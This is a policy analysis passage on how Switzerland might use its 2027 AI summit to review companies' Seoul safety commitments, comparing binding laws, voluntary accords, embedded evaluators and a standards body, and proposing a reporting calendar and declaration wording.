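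On 2 October, members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on extreme risks from the most capable models, and to support an international network for independent evaluation and verification.

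In November the Swiss government, the Federal Council, said it was willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons (cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament and one of the sponsors, writes in inside-it.ch's *Parldigi direkt* that the government has become keen on the subject after hesitating at first. He has an interest in saying so, but the motions the government agreed to accept are more demanding than Rösti's speeches.

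This is the clearest movement by any government since the incidents, though it is unclear how much the incidents contributed to it. The sponsors argued that AI's capabilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them, which was already true before July. A motion binds the Swiss government only if both chambers adopt it, and the second vote may not come before the spring. The reported demands are about new standards, so the government could meet most of them without asking anybody whether they kept their Seoul commitments.

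The United States has kept to voluntary arrangements. According to Brookings, the executive order of June 2026 says developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The White House's September accord with companies is also voluntary. The November bill for compulsory reviews came from a member of Congress, not from the administration. No government appears to have responded to the incidents by asking companies to account for their Seoul commitments.

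### Whether the law has overtaken the pledges

A Swiss official could reasonably ask why a summit should check voluntary promises when legislators are writing binding laws. Laws come with courts and penalties, which the Seoul text lacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and take the model off the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's similar law, and audits under Illinois law begin in 2028.

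For the largest American developers, legal enforcement is stronger than anything a summit could offer. If OpenAI broke its own framework, California's attorney general could take it to court, whereas a Swiss minister could only ask for an explanation. European law may even work on Mistral AI, which is overdue in publishing the framework it promised in Seoul. If the company's largest models meet the EU AI Act's test for systemic risk, it has to assess and limit that risk whether or not it publishes the framework.

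But the laws don't cover all the signatories. California requires a published framework only from companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which probably leaves out Inflection AI and Magic. IBM and Samsung have the revenue, but their models may be too small. The European rules apply to a foreign company only if it puts a model on the European market, and the duties on severe risks cover only the most capable models, so the Technology Innovation Institute and 01.AI may fall outside both sets of rules. Of these six companies, only Magic has a published framework on METR's list. The laws are therefore least likely to cover several of the companies with the worst records on the Seoul commitments.

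A company can also obey all of these laws and still break the most important promise, the one in clause IV to stop. Under California's law, companies write their own frameworks, so a framework that makes allowances for competitors is lawful. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but the company could keep developing it elsewhere.

A summit shouldn't repeat a regulator's work, so companies could send the host the documents they already prepare for California or the EU and, from 2028, any findings they can share from their Illinois audits. The host could then spend its time on the missing frameworks and the promise to stop.

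### The voluntary rivals

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The auditor improves on the purely internal oversight in the Seoul commitments. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, and an audit of internal controls won't necessarily test whether a company stopped work when its threshold required it to.

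The accord also covers only six companies, all of which have published safety frameworks. It does not cover the eight Seoul signatories that METR lists without one. Five American signatories are not members: Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic and Microsoft. If the auditors' findings become public, Switzerland could use them as evidence about the six members and concentrate on the other 14 signatories.

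Anthropic made a different offer in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see what outsiders usually can't, such as when a test result arrived, which safeguards were running and who decided to go ahead. How much they add to accountability depends on who chooses them and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. An evaluator could also confirm that a company was following its framework, including its allowances for competitors, without addressing clause IV.

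The third idea is a standards body, which could write common thresholds and tests so that companies no longer each set their own. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings argues that governments should accept the proposal only if civil society and governments take part and the standards can be enforced, as national regulators enforce international rules on bank capital. Otherwise the result could be another text that companies don't have to follow.

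China would be unlikely to accept standards from a body led by the United States, and three Seoul signatories are Chinese. A new body also could not write good tests by June 2027. The proposal is more useful for the long term. Rösti's certification scheme would need something like it, because a certificate means little until someone has written a standard and checked the company against it.

### Whose consent each mechanism needs

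Swiss officials might assume that any follow-up needs approval from Washington and Beijing. Some of it does, but the simplest parts need nobody's approval.

| Whose consent | What they could adopt | What happens if a company or country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The host alone | A register of past pledges, a request for reports, a public question session, conditions on speaking slots | The host publishes a blank entry or an unanswered question |
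| A group of willing governments | A register that passes from host to host, a small secretariat, collection of reports by safety institutes, reviews of each other's supervision, purchasing rules | The group goes ahead, but learns less about companies based elsewhere |
| The companies | A tighter clause IV, peer review, access to internal records, a new text that allows delisting | The old text still applies to any company that refuses the new one |
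| The United States and China | A declaration that both endorse, government reviews that cover most signatories, a verified joint pause | The declaration loses a major government, and the reviews and the pause lose most of their value |

The first row is stronger than it looks because the host decides who attends. According to UVEK and EDA, the core summit is open only to invited guests. Rösti wants the leaders of all the former host countries to come, while most other countries would send the ministers responsible for AI. The UK and South Korea should therefore have senior people in Geneva who could co-chair a session on the pledges their countries obtained.

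The second row depends heavily on the Emirates. There is no formal process for choosing hosts or handing over work, only an informal troika. Switzerland, India and the Emirates could agree to share a register at any time, but any of them could also quietly stop maintaining it.

Some governments may prefer to leave the subject to the United Nations. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, about a month before the Swiss summit. All 193 member states can take part, which gives it a legitimacy that three host governments lack. However, participants in a Brookings discussion found the first session abstract, and the Dialogue would be poorly suited to asking 20 companies about eight clauses each. Its mandate also covers only the May session, so it may not continue after that.

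The Dialogue could still help. The UN's scientific panel on AI is preparing a brief on how well governance instruments work, which might give Switzerland a neutral reason to raise the Seoul record. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), civil society groups and officials who met in Geneva the day after the July session called for the months before the New York session to produce "mechanisms and outcomes". Switzerland could present its questions for companies at the New York session, where governments it doesn't invite to the Geneva summit could comment on them.

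### A calendar for the smallest package

The smallest package worth adopting would be a register of the Seoul commitments, a request that all 20 signatories report against it, and a public session where ministers ask about the gaps. A full stocktake would also include an independent summary and joint decisions by the troika. The calendar below is reconstructed by working backwards from the summit, and no Swiss official has proposed it.

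| Date | What Switzerland does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2027 | Publishes the chair's account and gives the file to the Emirates | The Emirates, home to two signatories, lets the matter drop |
| 21 or 22 June | Holds a two-hour session in the main programme | The session moves to a side event, or companies send people who can't answer |
| 1 June | Publishes all the reports, with a blank entry for each missing one | Companies or their governments ask for a delay |
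| May | Presents its questions at the UN Dialogue in New York | Other governments say the subject belongs to the UN |
| 1 May | Receives the reports | Companies send links and brochures, or nothing |
| 1 March | Publishes the register and writes to the 20 companies | Officials get stuck on disputed cases such as IBM and Samsung |
| 31 January | Reserves the slot and names a chair from outside the host governments | The programme is already full |
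| December 2026 | Puts the plan in the year-end progress report to the Federal Council | Rösti leaves it out |

The December step is the weakest because nothing suggests that the government is considering such a plan. Under the draft decision in the released papers, the ministries would report on the preparations by the end of 2026 and could propose next steps, so December is the natural time for this step. The plan could still work if the government missed that date. If the letters went out on 1 April, companies would still have a month to reply, and most of those with frameworks could answer largely from existing documents. If the letters went out later, companies could fairly complain that they had no time.

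Money shouldn't be an obstacle, since the government is renting the hall anyway and a few officials could compile the register and send the letters. The harder problem is that Rösti wants AI companies to invest in Switzerland and may not want to begin by asking them why their documents are overdue. If Washington told American companies to stay away, the summit would also have far fewer participants. Switzerland could reduce that risk by calling the request an invitation and promising that the chair won't grade the companies. A session without grades would settle little about clause IV, but it would put the question to Anthropic and OpenAI in front of ministers for the first time and establish which of the eight companies still intend to publish a framework.

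The package doesn't need a line in the summit declaration, though one would help it last until 2028. Diplomats could copy this sentence: "We invite companies that made commitments at these summits to report on them publicly before each summit, and we ask each host to publish the reports and discuss them in open session."

The sentence imposes no new duties on the United States or China and names nobody to judge compliance, but the United States might still reject it as global governance, and the United Arab Emirates might not want the responsibility. Switzerland could then put the sentence in a separate statement with the governments that agreed, and hold its own session regardless. If the sentence were adopted, a later host that wanted to skip the session would at least have to explain why.

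The timing matters more than the exact wording, because the Delhi declaration was almost finished days before the summit opened. The Swiss working groups should therefore include the sentence in their first draft, probably by April. A delegation that proposes it in June would be asking other governments to reopen a text they have already settled.
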